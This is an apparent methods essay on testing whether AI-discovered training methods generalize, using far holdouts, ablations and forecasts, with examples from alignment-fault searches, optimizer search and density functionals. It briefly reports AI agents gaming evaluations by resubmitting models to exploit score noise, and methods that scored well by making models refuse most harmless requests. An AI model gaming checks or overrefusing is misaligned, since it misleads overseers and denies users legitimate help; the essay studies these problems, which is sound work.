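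*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a prediction model's drop in performance into parts due to harder examples of a familiar kind, a changed relationship between the inputs and the correct answer, and examples that were rare or absent in training. This helps researchers decide what to fix. A changed relationship could still mean either that the model learned a quirk of its training data or that it learned a sound rule but was tested where that rule doesn't apply.

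This subtraction assumes that harder material lowers every method's score by the same number of points, but it might instead lower every score by the same proportion. The baseline lost 15% of its score, and a 15% loss would take the method from 38% to 32.3%. Difficulty would then account for 5.7 points of the method's drop and the method itself for 20.3, which hardly changes the conclusion.

In other cases, the conclusion depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a baseline falls from 60% to 30% between two steps and a method falls from 80% to 50%. The method seems to transfer perfectly if measured by its gain in points, which is 20 at both steps, but the share of headroom it closes falls from 50% (20 of 40 points) to 29% (20 of 70). Researchers should choose a scale before they see the results, and report the raw scores so that readers can try another.

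Ceilings distort the comparison in the opposite direction, especially when the next step is a larger model. The gain in points shrinks as the baseline improves, even if the method works equally well, as in the earlier example of a method that halves errors. Floors also matter, because guessing gives 50% on a question with two possible answers, so a baseline already at 50% can't show that the material has become harder. Elo ratings allow comparisons between tasks with different units, but they ignore the margin of each win.

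### Measuring how far away a holdout is

A series of holdouts is graded only if the later ones are more distant. Medical researchers have a way to check this for clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. Researchers test these models on new patients in an external validation. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, point out that the new patients may be almost the same as the patients used to develop the model or very different, and that a good or bad result means something different in each case. They distinguish reproducibility (good performance on new samples from the same population) from transportability (good performance in a different but related population).

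Their framework has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two samples are.
2. Measure how well the model performs on the new sample.
3. Interpret the performance in light of the similarity, and adjust the model if necessary.

For the first step, they fit a membership model, which predicts which sample each patient came from. It uses the same patient characteristics as the prediction model, plus whether the patient turned out to have the disease. They summarize its performance with the c-statistic. If one patient is drawn at random from each sample, the c-statistic is the probability that the membership model assigns the development patient the higher probability of being from the development sample. A value of 0.5 means the model distinguishes the samples no better than chance, and 1 means it distinguishes them perfectly.

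Debray and colleagues tried this on a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, from seven patient characteristics and a blood test. The prediction model has its own c-statistic, the probability that it assigns a higher predicted risk to a patient with a clot than to a patient without one.

| Sample | Patients | Setting | Membership c | Prediction c | Calibration slope |
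|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,295 | Primary care | – | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Validation 1 | 791 | Primary care | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Validation 2 | 1,028 | Primary care | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Validation 3 | 1,756 | Secondary care | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.12 |

Validation 1 was an external validation, but it was almost indistinguishable from the development sample, so it tested only reproducibility. Care setting was also a poor guide to distance. Validation 2 came from primary care, like the development sample, but differed from it at least as much as the secondary-care sample did.

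The model ranked patients better in the two more distant samples than in the development sample. Debray and colleagues expected this from the first step, because the patients in those samples were more varied, and it is easier to rank people whose risks are far apart. An AI grader's score could likewise rise on a distant benchmark that mixes excellent and terrible answers, even if the grader had become no better at judging.

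The calibration slope in the table shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme. It is the $b$ in

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{actual}}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{predicted}})$$

where $\text{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. Debray and colleagues write that a slope between 0 and 1 usually means the model overfitted its development sample, but may also mean that the predictors have different effects in the new population. That is the ambiguity between overfitting and scope again. The membership model can help to resolve it. A low slope in a sample like Validation 1 points to overfitting, because there is little else to blame, whereas a low slope that appears only in dissimilar samples suggests that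 the effects have changed.

The amount of repair the model needs is also informative. If shifting all the predictions or rescaling them by one factor is enough, the model is still right about what predicts a clot. If researchers have to re-estimate the effects of individual predictors or add new ones, it may be wrong about that.

The membership model uses only recorded characteristics. In Validation 3, the predicted risks were too low overall, and Debray and colleagues suspect that the prediction model lacked important predictors. A sample can also be too uniform to test part of a model. Almost nobody in Validation 2 used oral contraceptives, so that sample could not show whether contraceptive use still predicted clots.

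Later medical guidance, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, repeats the advice to measure how related the samples are. But according to *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, researchers externally validate only about 14% of clinical prediction models, and about a third of the 90 publications it examined closely were vague about what kind of transfer they were testing. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* says that one good external result does not make a model valid everywhere, and recommends testing across many places and over time.

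For AI methods, the membership model should work when the holdout is a new dataset. Researchers can train a classifier to tell development questions from holdout questions, and if the classifier can't tell them apart, they should not call the holdout distant. The membership model is much less useful when the holdout is a new model family. With only two families, a classifier could easily separate them by writing style, which may have nothing to do with whether the method works.

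### A series for ten alignment failures

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues includes several of these steps for methods that AI agents found. For each of ten faults in small open models, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching. They trained and scored between 44 and 221 methods per fault, training each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents' combined score was the geometric mean of the shares of headroom closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark.

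Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on an unseen benchmark and on a larger model. The table shows the headroom closed during the search and what changed in each test.

| Fault | Headroom closed in search | Unseen benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | Agents using tools | Qwen 2B to Qwen 4B |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | Olmo 7B to Phi 14B |
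| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from the same collection | Llama 3B to Phi 14B |
| Sycophancy (caving to the user's opinion) | 26% | New dataset with repeated pushback | Qwen 2B to Qwen 4B |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B |
| Jailbreaks (tricks to obtain harmful help) | 67% | New kind of jailbreak | Phi 3.8B to Olmo 7B |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation | Phi 3.8B to Phi 14B |
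| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | Llama 3B to Llama 8B |
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventures | Qwen 2B to Qwen 4B |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes, new occupations | Olmo 7B to Phi 14B |

The top-scoring methods beat the untrained models on all ten unseen benchmarks, but those benchmarks are not equally distant. The power-seeking test is almost a near holdout, because it used other games from a collection already in the development set. The prompt-injection test moved to agents that use tools.

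The gain also held on the larger models, which were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. In four of the ten cases, including the one with the largest jump in size, the model family changed as well. If a method had failed in one of these four, it would have been unclear whether size or family was responsible. Since none failed, these four cases are evidence of transfer across both, though the other six provide no evidence about new families.

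Chen and colleagues chose methods for the larger models by taking the leading methods from the search and picking whichever did best on the unseen benchmark. They then scored the larger models on the same benchmark, which complicates the results. A method that happened to suit those questions would have had an advantage in both the selection and the scoring.

Their behavioral audits avoid this problem because they did not use the audit results to select methods. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. A judge then scores the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. The scenarios target the same fault as the benchmarks but share none of their formats. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns, and this held for the larger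 models too.

Chen and colleagues ran the untrained model at every step, so they had the first control. They didn't tune a method on any of the far tests, so it isn't clear how much more anyone could have gained there. They also had no fresh near holdout for most faults, so they can't say how much of the 26% to 96% came from selection. They acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upward. Of the 39 methods that they confirmed as cheating, 26 came from agents that resubmitted the same model in the hope that noise would raise its score, though none of these became a reported method.

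In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The search optimized the Petri score directly in this experiment, so the 65% is a development score and not a further step in the series. Anthropic also notes that the team did not test whether any of the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a deployed model might undergo.

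### Narrow and broad objectives

Chen and colleagues also tested whether these methods transferred because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. In the narrow prompt-injection search described earlier, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on Open Prompt Injection, the search's only benchmark, but made little or no progress on two others.

A larger version of the experiment used jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, Phi-4-mini, and each team saw scores from only one benchmark. Together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. The table shows how much of the headroom the median agent's best method closed.

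| Benchmark that guided the search | Headroom closed on it |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Almost none of this carried over. Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three measures that its search had not used, and the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero for every team. One measure is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, so a near-zero average could have hidden a trade-off in which the model refused more of everything. But for each team, one measure rose and two fell, so the score on at least one of the two jailbreak benchmarks must have fallen.

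Refusing more was nevertheless an easy way to score well. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A search with one benchmark and no check for excessive refusals would probably have selected one of the rejected methods.

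The broad search makes it much harder to defend the narrow prompt-injection search's winner as a sound method for attacks like those in Open Prompt Injection. Researchers might have made that defense if they had seen only the narrow search. The broad search used the same model and included Open Prompt Injection among its three benchmarks, and its winner had a geometric mean of 79%. No share can exceed 100%, so this winner must have closed at least 0.79³, or about 49%, on each benchmark. On Open Prompt Injection, it therefore scored at most 22 points lower than the narrow method, and possibly no lower. It also worked on the unseen tool-use benchmark.

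Success after broadening the objective is evidence that the original method was overfitted, because it shows that the limit came from what the search rewarded. If the task had imposed the limit, a broader search should have failed, or succeeded only by losing much of the original score. This argument requires success on a benchmark the search has not seen. Once researchers add a benchmark to the objective, it is no longer a holdout, and a search could do well on three such benchmarks by finding a separate trick for each.

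A broader search might also succeed just because it was longer or luckier. Goldie and colleagues kept the amount of search constant by having a language model revise an algorithm-writing agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 tasks. In areas of machine learning not used in the revisions, the agent's Elo rating on unseen datasets rose with the number of tasks, from 983 to 994, 1000 and 1024. The effect is modest, since the gap between the lowest and highest ratings corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, and the intervals overlap slightly. In areas used in the revisions, the rating rose more, from 965 to 1067. Ratings on the development datasets showed no such trend, so anyone who looked only at those would have missed the benefit.

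A failed broader search is weaker evidence for limited scope than a successful one is for overfitting. Suppose the two explanations initially seem equally likely. A broader search has a 70% chance of finding a method that works in both places if the limit is avoidable (overfitting), and a 10% chance of appearing to find one if the limit is inherent (limited scope). Success then makes overfitting seven times as likely as limited scope, while failure makes limited scope only three times as likely as overfitting. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic whenever searches often miss methods that exist.

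## Following far-holdout scores through a search

A series of holdouts tests one finished method on several kinds of material. Researchers can also keep the far holdout fixed and test the earlier methods that led to the final one. If the final method fails, these tests show whether any earlier method worked on the far holdout and, if so, roughly when in the search later methods stopped working on it.

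The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the search, decide which methods to save, such as every new best or the current best after every tenth candidate.
2. Run the search with no access to the far holdout.
3. After the search ends, score the baseline and every saved method on the far holdout, and on a fresh near holdout if there is one.
4. Plot the gain over the baseline against the number of candidates tried, with a separate curve for the development score and for each holdout.

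The development curve means little by itself, because the best score so far can never fall. In the earlier example, all 150 candidates are equal to the baseline and their scores have 2 points of noise. The leader would seem to be ahead by about 3.1 points after 10 candidates, 4.5 after 50 and 5.3 after 150, which looks like steady progress with diminishing returns. On the far holdout, the same leaders would show no gain on average.

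All the saved methods are scored on the same far questions. If those questions are harder than the development questions, the whole far curve will be lower, but difficulty alone can't explain a bend partway through the search unless the scores hit a ceiling or a floor.

Noise can easily hide how scores change during a search. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) reports a search for better interfaces for computer-use agents, using 16 validation tasks. The starting version scored 44.1%, and the best first-evaluation score of any version was 55.3%. But six evaluations of one saved version ranged from 41.8% to 59.1%, a wider spread than the apparent improvement. After repeated evaluations, the best average was between 51% and 54%.

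Noise can also create a false peak. If ten saved methods are equally good and each score has independent noise, there is a 90% chance that the highest score won't be the last one, so the curve will seem to rise and then fall. Researchers can guard against this by deciding in advance which stages to compare, such as the halfway point and the end, or by retesting the apparent peak and the final method on additional far-holdout material.

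### Four shapes

The development score rises in all four cases below, so the cases differ only in how the far-holdout score changes. "Rises" means performance improves, even if the measure is an error that goes down.

| Far curve | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | The search is finding improvements that carry over | The far material shares a quirk with the development set |
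| Rises, then levels off | Early changes carry over and later ones don't | The far holdout has no headroom left |
| Never moves | Nothing the search found carries over | The far material lacks a prerequisite or headroom |
| Rises, then falls | Later changes improve the development score at the expense of the far score | Useful specialization, or noise |

*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes a search for AI agents that answer questions within a price limit by choosing which language models to call. In all four runs, the held-out score rose at each successive saved stage. In one run, on a coding benchmark, it rose from 0.691 to 0.721, 0.823 and finally 0.863. The paper treats these rises as evidence against overfitting, on the grounds that an overfitted search should peak and then decline on held-out data.

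That is good evidence that the search didn't just pick lucky candidates. However, the held-out questions came from the same benchmarks as the development questions, so they were a near holdout. The expected pattern is also too narrow, since an overfitted search can leave the far score flat rather than lower it.

A shared quirk can make both curves rise. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studies searches for harnesses, the code around a language model that prepares its prompts and handles its answers. With one harness, a small model answered 60% of the mathematics questions in the test set correctly. It got all 53 questions that included a particular answer option, which the paper calls the meta-option, but only 22 of the other 71. The search and validation questions had the same quirk, so a good test score couldn't reveal the problem.

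Both curves can also rise because later harnesses call the model more often. That may be a real improvement, but it comes from using more compute. To find out whether the design itself got better, researchers should compare saved methods using the same amount of compute.

### The task-selection search

In the task-selection search by Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, a coding agent saw results from six models but not from a seventh, and the far score hardly moved.

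| Error, in percentage points | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six visible models | 2.43 | 0.01 | −2.42 |
| Seventh model | 3.90 | 4.00 | +0.10 |
| Gap | 1.47 | 3.99 | +2.52 |

The gap was already 1.47 points at the start of the search, so the final gap of 3.99 points overstates the search's effect. The seventh model may be harder to predict than the other six, or the first candidate may already have suited those six, since the agent had their results when it wrote it.

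The search added the other 2.52 points. Of these, 2.42 came from the fall in visible error and only 0.10 from a worse result on the seventh model. So the search made the visible error badly misleading but barely damaged the method. Anyone who used the final method in place of the first would lose almost nothing, as long as they didn't expect an error of 0.01 on other models.

The agent's low visible error is unsurprising because that error averages only 12 numbers, one for partial credit and one for full completion for each of six models. The agent could change both how a method selected tasks and how it turned the results into a prediction, so it had many ways to match those numbers.

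With a single held-out model, we can't tell whether the rise of 0.10 is due to chance, or whether the error would have stayed flat on other new models. The starting error of 2.43 is an average, so some of the six models may have had errors close to 3.90, in which case the seventh isn't unusual. Or the seventh may behave so differently from the rest that no method developed on the six could predict it well, even though such a method would work on an eighth.

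Aggarwal and colleagues could find out by repeating the whole search seven times, hiding a different model each time. They already have the results for all seven models, so this would require more work from the coding agent but no new computer-use runs. If the far curve were flat for nearly every hidden model, the search would be overfitting in general. If it were flat only for this one, limited scope would be a better explanation.

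### Gains by leaderboard position

Researchers who didn't save methods by stage can still compare them by rank. Chen and colleagues did this for two of the ten alignment failures in their August 2026 study. They ranked every method that had a positive combined score and passed their check for damage to general ability. They took methods from four positions in the ranking and ran 100 three-turn Petri audits on each, scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

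| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the top method improved performance by 6.6 points and the middle method by 6.2. For deception, the top method was no better than the middle one. Their scores differed by 0.3, well within the uncertainty of about 0.6 on each score. The lowest-ranked deception method made the model significantly worse than no training, even though its combined benchmark score was slightly positive.

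Chen and colleagues present the flattening as an open question and offer three readings:

- The benchmarks may have a ceiling. Once a method satisfies them, a higher score need not correspond to anything the audit measures.
- The models may be close to the safest behavior they can reach. They all have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and each method gets only a short training run.
- The returns may be log-linear, meaning that each equal percentage increase in the benchmark score buys the same improvement in the audit. In that case nothing is really flattening, and the curve only looks flat on an ordinary axis.

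Only the ceiling reading comes close to overfitting. It would mean that methods in the upper half of the leaderboard differ mainly in how well they suit these particular benchmarks. The winner's curse adds to this.

It is more plausible that the small models have reached their limit on prompt injection than on deception. The prompt injection score of 2.5 is already close to the best possible score of 1, whereas the deception score of 5.4 leaves a lot of room for improvement, though a small model might be unable to do better. Training the same models directly against the audit would be one way to check. If that lowered the deception score to 3, the models would not be at their limit. Testing twenty positions instead of four would help evaluate the log-linear reading.

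This comparison also leaves out when agents found each method. An agent may have found a high-ranking method early in the search, so the table doesn't show that the later hours were wasted. It does suggest that, within the upper half of the leaderboard, a higher benchmark score is a poor reason to expect safer behavior in an audit.

### Meta-overfitting in the search for Lion

Well before AI agents ran such searches, researchers had described a curve that rises and then falls. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used an evolutionary search at Google to find an optimizer called Lion. The search started with copies of AdamW, written as a short program. It repeatedly picked a good program, made a random change such as inserting or deleting a line, and added the result to a population of 1,000 while removing the oldest member. One search generated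 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but the team had to run only 20,000 to 30,000 because most duplicated earlier ones.

To afford even that many, they scored programs on proxy tasks, small training jobs that took up to 20 minutes on a single chip. The jobs they actually cared about were more than 10,000 times larger. They therefore also tested programs on larger "meta-validation" tasks. They defined meta-overfitting as what happens when the search score keeps rising but the meta-validation score declines. (Schneider and colleagues later used the same word for the difference between two error rates, which can be positive even if nothing declines.)

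The team plotted two searches using a meta-validation task about 500 times larger than the proxy. One began to meta-overfit after about 15% of the search. The other began after about 90% and reached a better meta-validation score. Across 50 searches, half began to meta-overfit early, while a long tail began much later. The later a search began to meta-overfit, the better its best program tended to perform on the larger task.

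That relationship is partly built in, because a search whose meta-validation score is still rising at 90% has had more time to reach a high value than one that peaked at 15%. A late peak is therefore a good sign, but it doesn't explain why some searches generalize better. In the search that peaked at 15%, a team that kept only the last program would have spent the remaining 85% making its result worse for large models.

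Testing every program on large tasks would have taken far too long. If the time grows in proportion to size, a task 500 times larger than a 20-minute job takes about a week. Chen, Liang and colleagues used what they call funnel selection. They tested promising programs from the proxy task on a task 10 times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times larger. A program that relied on something peculiar to tiny training jobs had two chances to fail before it used much compute.

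The team then simplified the surviving program by hand and tested the result, Lion, on full-sized jobs. Lion improved the accuracy of one type of image model by about 2 points. Its advantage over AdamW was smaller when training used small batches, and it was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets. The method chosen through funnel selection therefore carried over to much larger tasks, but there were still limits on where it helped.

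### When a fall reflects specialization

A falling far curve doesn't prove that a search has overfitted. Tools often get better at one job by getting worse at others, so the far score can fall even if every change improved the program for its intended use. For example, someone who trains thousands of tiny models for 20 minutes each might sensibly prefer the last program in the Lion search to the one that did best on large tasks.

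This objection holds only if the later method is better at the intended job. Researchers can check by comparing the peak method and the final method on a fresh near holdout, which in the Lion example would mean new 20-minute training jobs. If the final method isn't better there, the search lowered far-holdout performance without improving near-holdout performance.

If the final method is better on fresh near data, the gain is real. As with the kernels, the loss on far data was still unnecessary if another method scores as well on near data without that loss. Researchers might find one among the saved methods or by running a second search. The gain may also be too small to justify the loss. Losing 10 points on new model families to gain half a point on the old one is a poor trade for most people, even if both figures are accurate.

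The claim that a method is specialized rather than overfitted is more convincing if its far-holdout score starts to fall at a change that would obviously hurt performance elsewhere. In the kernel searches that Gallego traced, for example, people could see from the code at the point where the two scores separated what the kernel was specialized for, and decide whether they needed it.

### Two models search for density functionals

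A search in chemistry allows this comparison. Chemists use density functional theory to calculate the energy of molecules from the distribution of their electrons. They have no usable exact formula for one term, the exchange-correlation functional, so they approximate it. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite ωB97M-V, one of the best approximations designed by people.

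They fitted each candidate's parameters on a training split of a chemical database, scored the candidate on a validation split, and kept a test split for the final report. Because the test split came from the same database, it was much closer to the training data than a new kind of chemistry would have been. The search also penalized candidates that violated basic physical laws.

Two models, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each ran the search twice for 400 iterations, once with three physical constraints and once with the same constraints plus a requirement that the result should not depend on how finely the computer divides up space. The table gives errors in kilocalories per mole, and the last column shows how much the gap between test and validation error grew from its value for ωB97M-V.

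| Functional | Validation error | Test error | Test minus validation | Gap added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V, the starting point | 4.02 | 3.64 | −0.38 | – |
| Seed 2.0, three constraints | 3.65 | 3.41 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| Seed 2.0, four constraints | 3.78 | 3.44 | −0.34 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4, three constraints | 3.74 | 3.78 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4, four constraints | 3.65 | 3.96 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

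The original functional had a lower error on the test split than on the validation split, so directly comparing a new functional's two errors would understate the overfitting. For example, GPT-5.4's functional with three constraints has nearly equal errors on both splits, but the difference between its test and validation errors grew by 0.42 relative to the original functional.

The best Seed functional and GPT-5.4's functional with four constraints have the same validation error, 3.65. On the test split, the Seed functional was 6% better than the original, and GPT-5.4's was 9% worse. GPT-5.4's functional can't be defended as a specialist, because it is no more accurate than the Seed functional on the validation data.

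The paper's headline figures combine the validation and test splits, which obscures some of this. On the combined splits, the best Seed functional is 9% better than the original, and both GPT-5.4 functionals are about 4% better, even though the GPT-5.4 functionals are worse than the original on the test split alone.

Duston and colleagues trace the difference to how the models searched. The system assigned each new candidate a parent to build on, usually at random, to maintain a variety of ideas. GPT-5.4 tended to make small changes to the current best functional instead of building on the assigned parent. Seed 2.0 proposed more varied formulas.

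Another experiment suggests that this habit matters more than the choice of model. The team had divided the candidates into populations that evolved mostly on their own. When they merged these into one and made the search favor top performers, Seed 2.0 overfitted too. It produced the lowest validation error of any run, 3.64, with a test error of 4.09. Of the functional's 65 numbers, 61 were copied unchanged from its parent and only 4 were refitted. Its validation error was 0.01 lower than that of the best Seed functional, but its test error was 0.68 higher.

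When the team extended a search with four constraints from 400 to 800 iterations, the validation error fell slightly while the test error rose substantially. They attribute this to hundreds of small changes that gradually leaked information about the validation split. The results are good evidence that a validation score can stop being useful partway through a search. They are weak evidence that Seed 2.0 is generally the better searcher, because there were so few searches per model.

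A good far-holdout score also covers only what the far holdout tests. Without penalties for breaking physical laws, Seed 2.0 found a functional with a test error of 3.49, better than the original. But the functional violated all four constraints. For instance, swapping the labels of the two electron spin directions changed the energy it gave, when the energy should have stayed the same.

### Stopping or steering with the far curve

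Researchers who see the far curve peak at candidate 40 will naturally want to use that candidate. This may well be the right choice, but it uses the far score to select the method, which makes the far holdout part of the development set. Candidate 40's far score is then subject to the winner's curse.

Choosing once among 16 saved methods uses at most four bits of feedback. By the leakage bound discussed earlier, that is harmless with thousands of independent instances, but not with one or two model families. Using the far score to steer the search is worse, because the score can then influence every new candidate. Researchers also use up the holdout if they look at the curve, redesign the search and run it again, even if the agents never see a far score.

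Choosing by validation score can still be worth the drawbacks. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system that improves harnesses for coding agents, compared the harness with the best validation score to the one from the final round. The harness chosen by validation did at least as well on the test in 15 of 18 runs, scoring up to 6.8 points higher, and was never more than 1.6 points worse. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) found that choosing by validation improved the average test result for all ten of its search strategies. *Harness-Delta Attribution*, however, found that validation helped in some of its 16 settings but did not reliably prevent overfitting.

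The simplest safeguard is to divide the far material before the search, use one part to stop or steer the search, and keep the other for a single final score. Researchers should divide it by model family or task type rather than by question, because all the questions for one family share its peculiarities.

*VERSE* used a version of this arrangement. After each round, the agent received a short summary of validation results, including the overall accuracy and which tasks its latest edit had fixed or broken. The search used only Python material, while the final tests included 107 newer tasks in five programming languages. This separate test was important because the summaries gave the agent much more information than a yes-or-no answer would have.

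Chen and colleagues used the Petri audits as their separate test. Duston and colleagues moved two unusual large molecules from the test split to the validation split so that the search could learn from them. That is a legitimate use of distant data, but the final test can no longer measure how well the functionals handle molecules as unfamiliar as those two were.

A team with only one far family has to choose between using it to improve the method and using it to support a claim about new families. To support a claim, the team can fix a stopping rule based on near data alone, such as ending the search after 100 candidates, and report the far score of the method leading at that point. It can still plot the far scores of the earlier methods afterward, as long as it doesn't replace the reported method with one that looks better on the plot.

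## Predicting failures from how a method works

A curve of far-holdout scores can show when a search went wrong, but it doesn't explain why a method fails on one kind of material and works on another. A team that knows which part of a method produces the gain can propose a reason and test it, by saying in advance where the method will fail. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run component ablations on the development domain, removing or altering one part at a time.
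2. Find the part that carries most of the gain.
3. Name the prerequisite that this part needs.
4. Measure the prerequisite in each new domain without running the method.
5. Record which domains should fail, what counts as failure and the threshold used.
6. Run the method in every domain, including those where it should work.

The first step can go wrong if a search picked its winner partly because of a lucky training run. Each altered version needs a new run, which won't have the same luck, so every component will seem to matter. To avoid this, researchers should also retrain the complete method with new random seeds and score all the versions on fresh near data.

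### A forecast for label correction

The label-correction method from the weak-to-strong search is a good example because Wen and colleagues published pseudocode for it. It combines the teacher's labels with the untrained student's preferences, and where the teacher seems unreliable, the corrected label depends almost entirely on those preferences.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the method gains 12 points over training on the teacher's raw labels. The gain falls by 1 point without the second round of estimation, by 2 with a single prompt wording, and by 10 when an even 50–50 split replaces the student's preferences, so those preferences account for most of the gain. A team may already have such results, since Wen and colleagues' agents usually ran extensive ablations during the search and removed parts that did nothing.

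The ablation doesn't show why the preferences help. They might help because they are accurate, because they are strong, or because the student and the teacher make different mistakes. To find out, the team could reverse a random tenth of the preferences, then a fifth, and see how quickly the gain disappears. If it disappears while the preferences remain as strong as before, the gain depends on their accuracy.

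A short calculation suggests where the threshold should be. Suppose the teacher is right 65% of the time and the untrained student 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the student is right with probability

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.35}{0.80 \times 0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.20} \approx 0.68$$

The method therefore uses the student's labels, and 80% of the corrected labels are right. In a new domain, the student might be right only 55% of the time but express its preferences just as strongly. If the method still uses the student's labels, only 55% will be right, 10 points fewer than if the team had kept the teacher's labels. So the method should help where the untrained student is more accurate than the teacher and do harm where it isn't. The real method weighs each example separately, so the threshold won't be this exact.

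The team now measures both accuracies on 200 labeled examples from each of eight new domains.

| Domain | Teacher | Untrained student | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies from a new source | 65% | 78% | Works |
| Easy mathematics | 70% | 88% | Works |
| Competition mathematics | 61% | 50% | Fails |
| Easy code | 66% | 80% | Works |
| Hard code | 62% | 51% | Fails |
| Science questions | 64% | 79% | Works |
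| Summaries | 63% | 75% | Works |
| Translations into rare languages | 68% | 55% | Fails |

Each difference between student and teacher has a standard error of at most about 5 points, and every difference in the table is more than twice that. The team should make no forecast for a domain that is closer to the threshold.

### Why the explanation for code was not a forecast

Wen and colleagues attributed one idea's failure on code to weak zero-shot predictions, but only after the test. Code differs from chat and mathematics in many other ways. Programs are often long, and one wrong character can break them. Any of these differences could explain a single failure.

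The same explanation would have been a real forecast if the team had published it before the test, since the idea might have worked on code and proved them wrong. Making the forecast would also have taken little extra work, because their baselines already included zero-shot prompting on all three tasks.

Wen and colleagues make one prediction, that an idea relying on a strong model's zero-shot ability might fail on small models. This is the right kind of claim, but "might" is compatible with any result. To make it testable, they would have to name the models and say how accurate the zero-shot predictions must be for the idea to work.

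In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Measuring their strength beforehand could also have been useful, and it requires neither labels nor training. Wen and colleagues conclude that an idea transfers only if the structure it exploits can "show up again in the new setting", and here someone could have checked for that structure first.

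Other ideas from the same search have different prerequisites. The last column of this table is inferred from the pseudocode, and nobody has tested it.

| Idea | Chat PGR | What it does | What it probably needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Trains on the half of the examples whose teacher labels best fit the student's internal representations | Examples that the student represents similarly have the same correct answer |
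| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Trains first on the half that the teacher is most confident about | The teacher is more often right when it is confident |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens the labels of examples whose loss hardly falls during training | Loss falls less on wrongly labeled examples |

Overlap Density and MDL Curriculum could fail on different tasks. The student may barely distinguish a correct program from a copy with one wrong character, so Overlap Density should struggle on code. MDL Curriculum should work on code if the teacher can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Predicting that one method will fail and the other will succeed on the same task is a better test than predicting one failure, because a generally difficult task would hurt both.

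### How much a correct forecast is worth

Suppose the method fails in exactly the three domains that the team named. The number of ways to choose three domains from eight is

$$\binom{8}{3} = \frac{8 \times 7 \times 6}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 56$$

Someone who picked three at random would have a 1 in 56 chance, or about 1.8%, of naming all three failures. Getting two right is much less impressive. Of the 56 possible choices, 15 contain exactly two of the failures, so a random guesser gets at least two right 29% of the time.

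Failures are much harder to predict by chance when there are more domains. A random guess at which domains a method will fail on is right 1 time in 4 with four domains and one failure, but only 1 time in 8,008 with 16 domains and six failures.

The calculation treats all choices of three domains as equally likely, which gives a correct prediction too much credit if some domains tend to fail together. If a team's eight domains are three coding benchmarks and five collections of chat, the team could name the three coding benchmarks from a single guess that the method won't work on code, without understanding the method.

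Random choice is also a low standard, and a simple rival forecast is a better one, such as that the method will fail wherever the teacher is least accurate. In the example, the rival forecast would be competition mathematics, hard code and summaries, and two of the three would be correct. The two forecasts differ only on summaries and translations. Including both easy and hard versions of mathematics and code also helps to distinguish forecasts, because it separates the effect of the student's accuracy from that of the subject.

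The five successes are as important as the three failures, because a method that was badly ported or gained nothing anywhere would also fail in the three named domains.

A correct forecast is evidence that the team has found the method's actual limit, but even a perfect forecast doesn't prove that the search avoided overfitting. If a method chooses the most frequent answer to each problem, for example, a team can measure how often that answer is right in eight new datasets and correctly predict every failure, even if the search had overfit.

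### When the forecast is wrong

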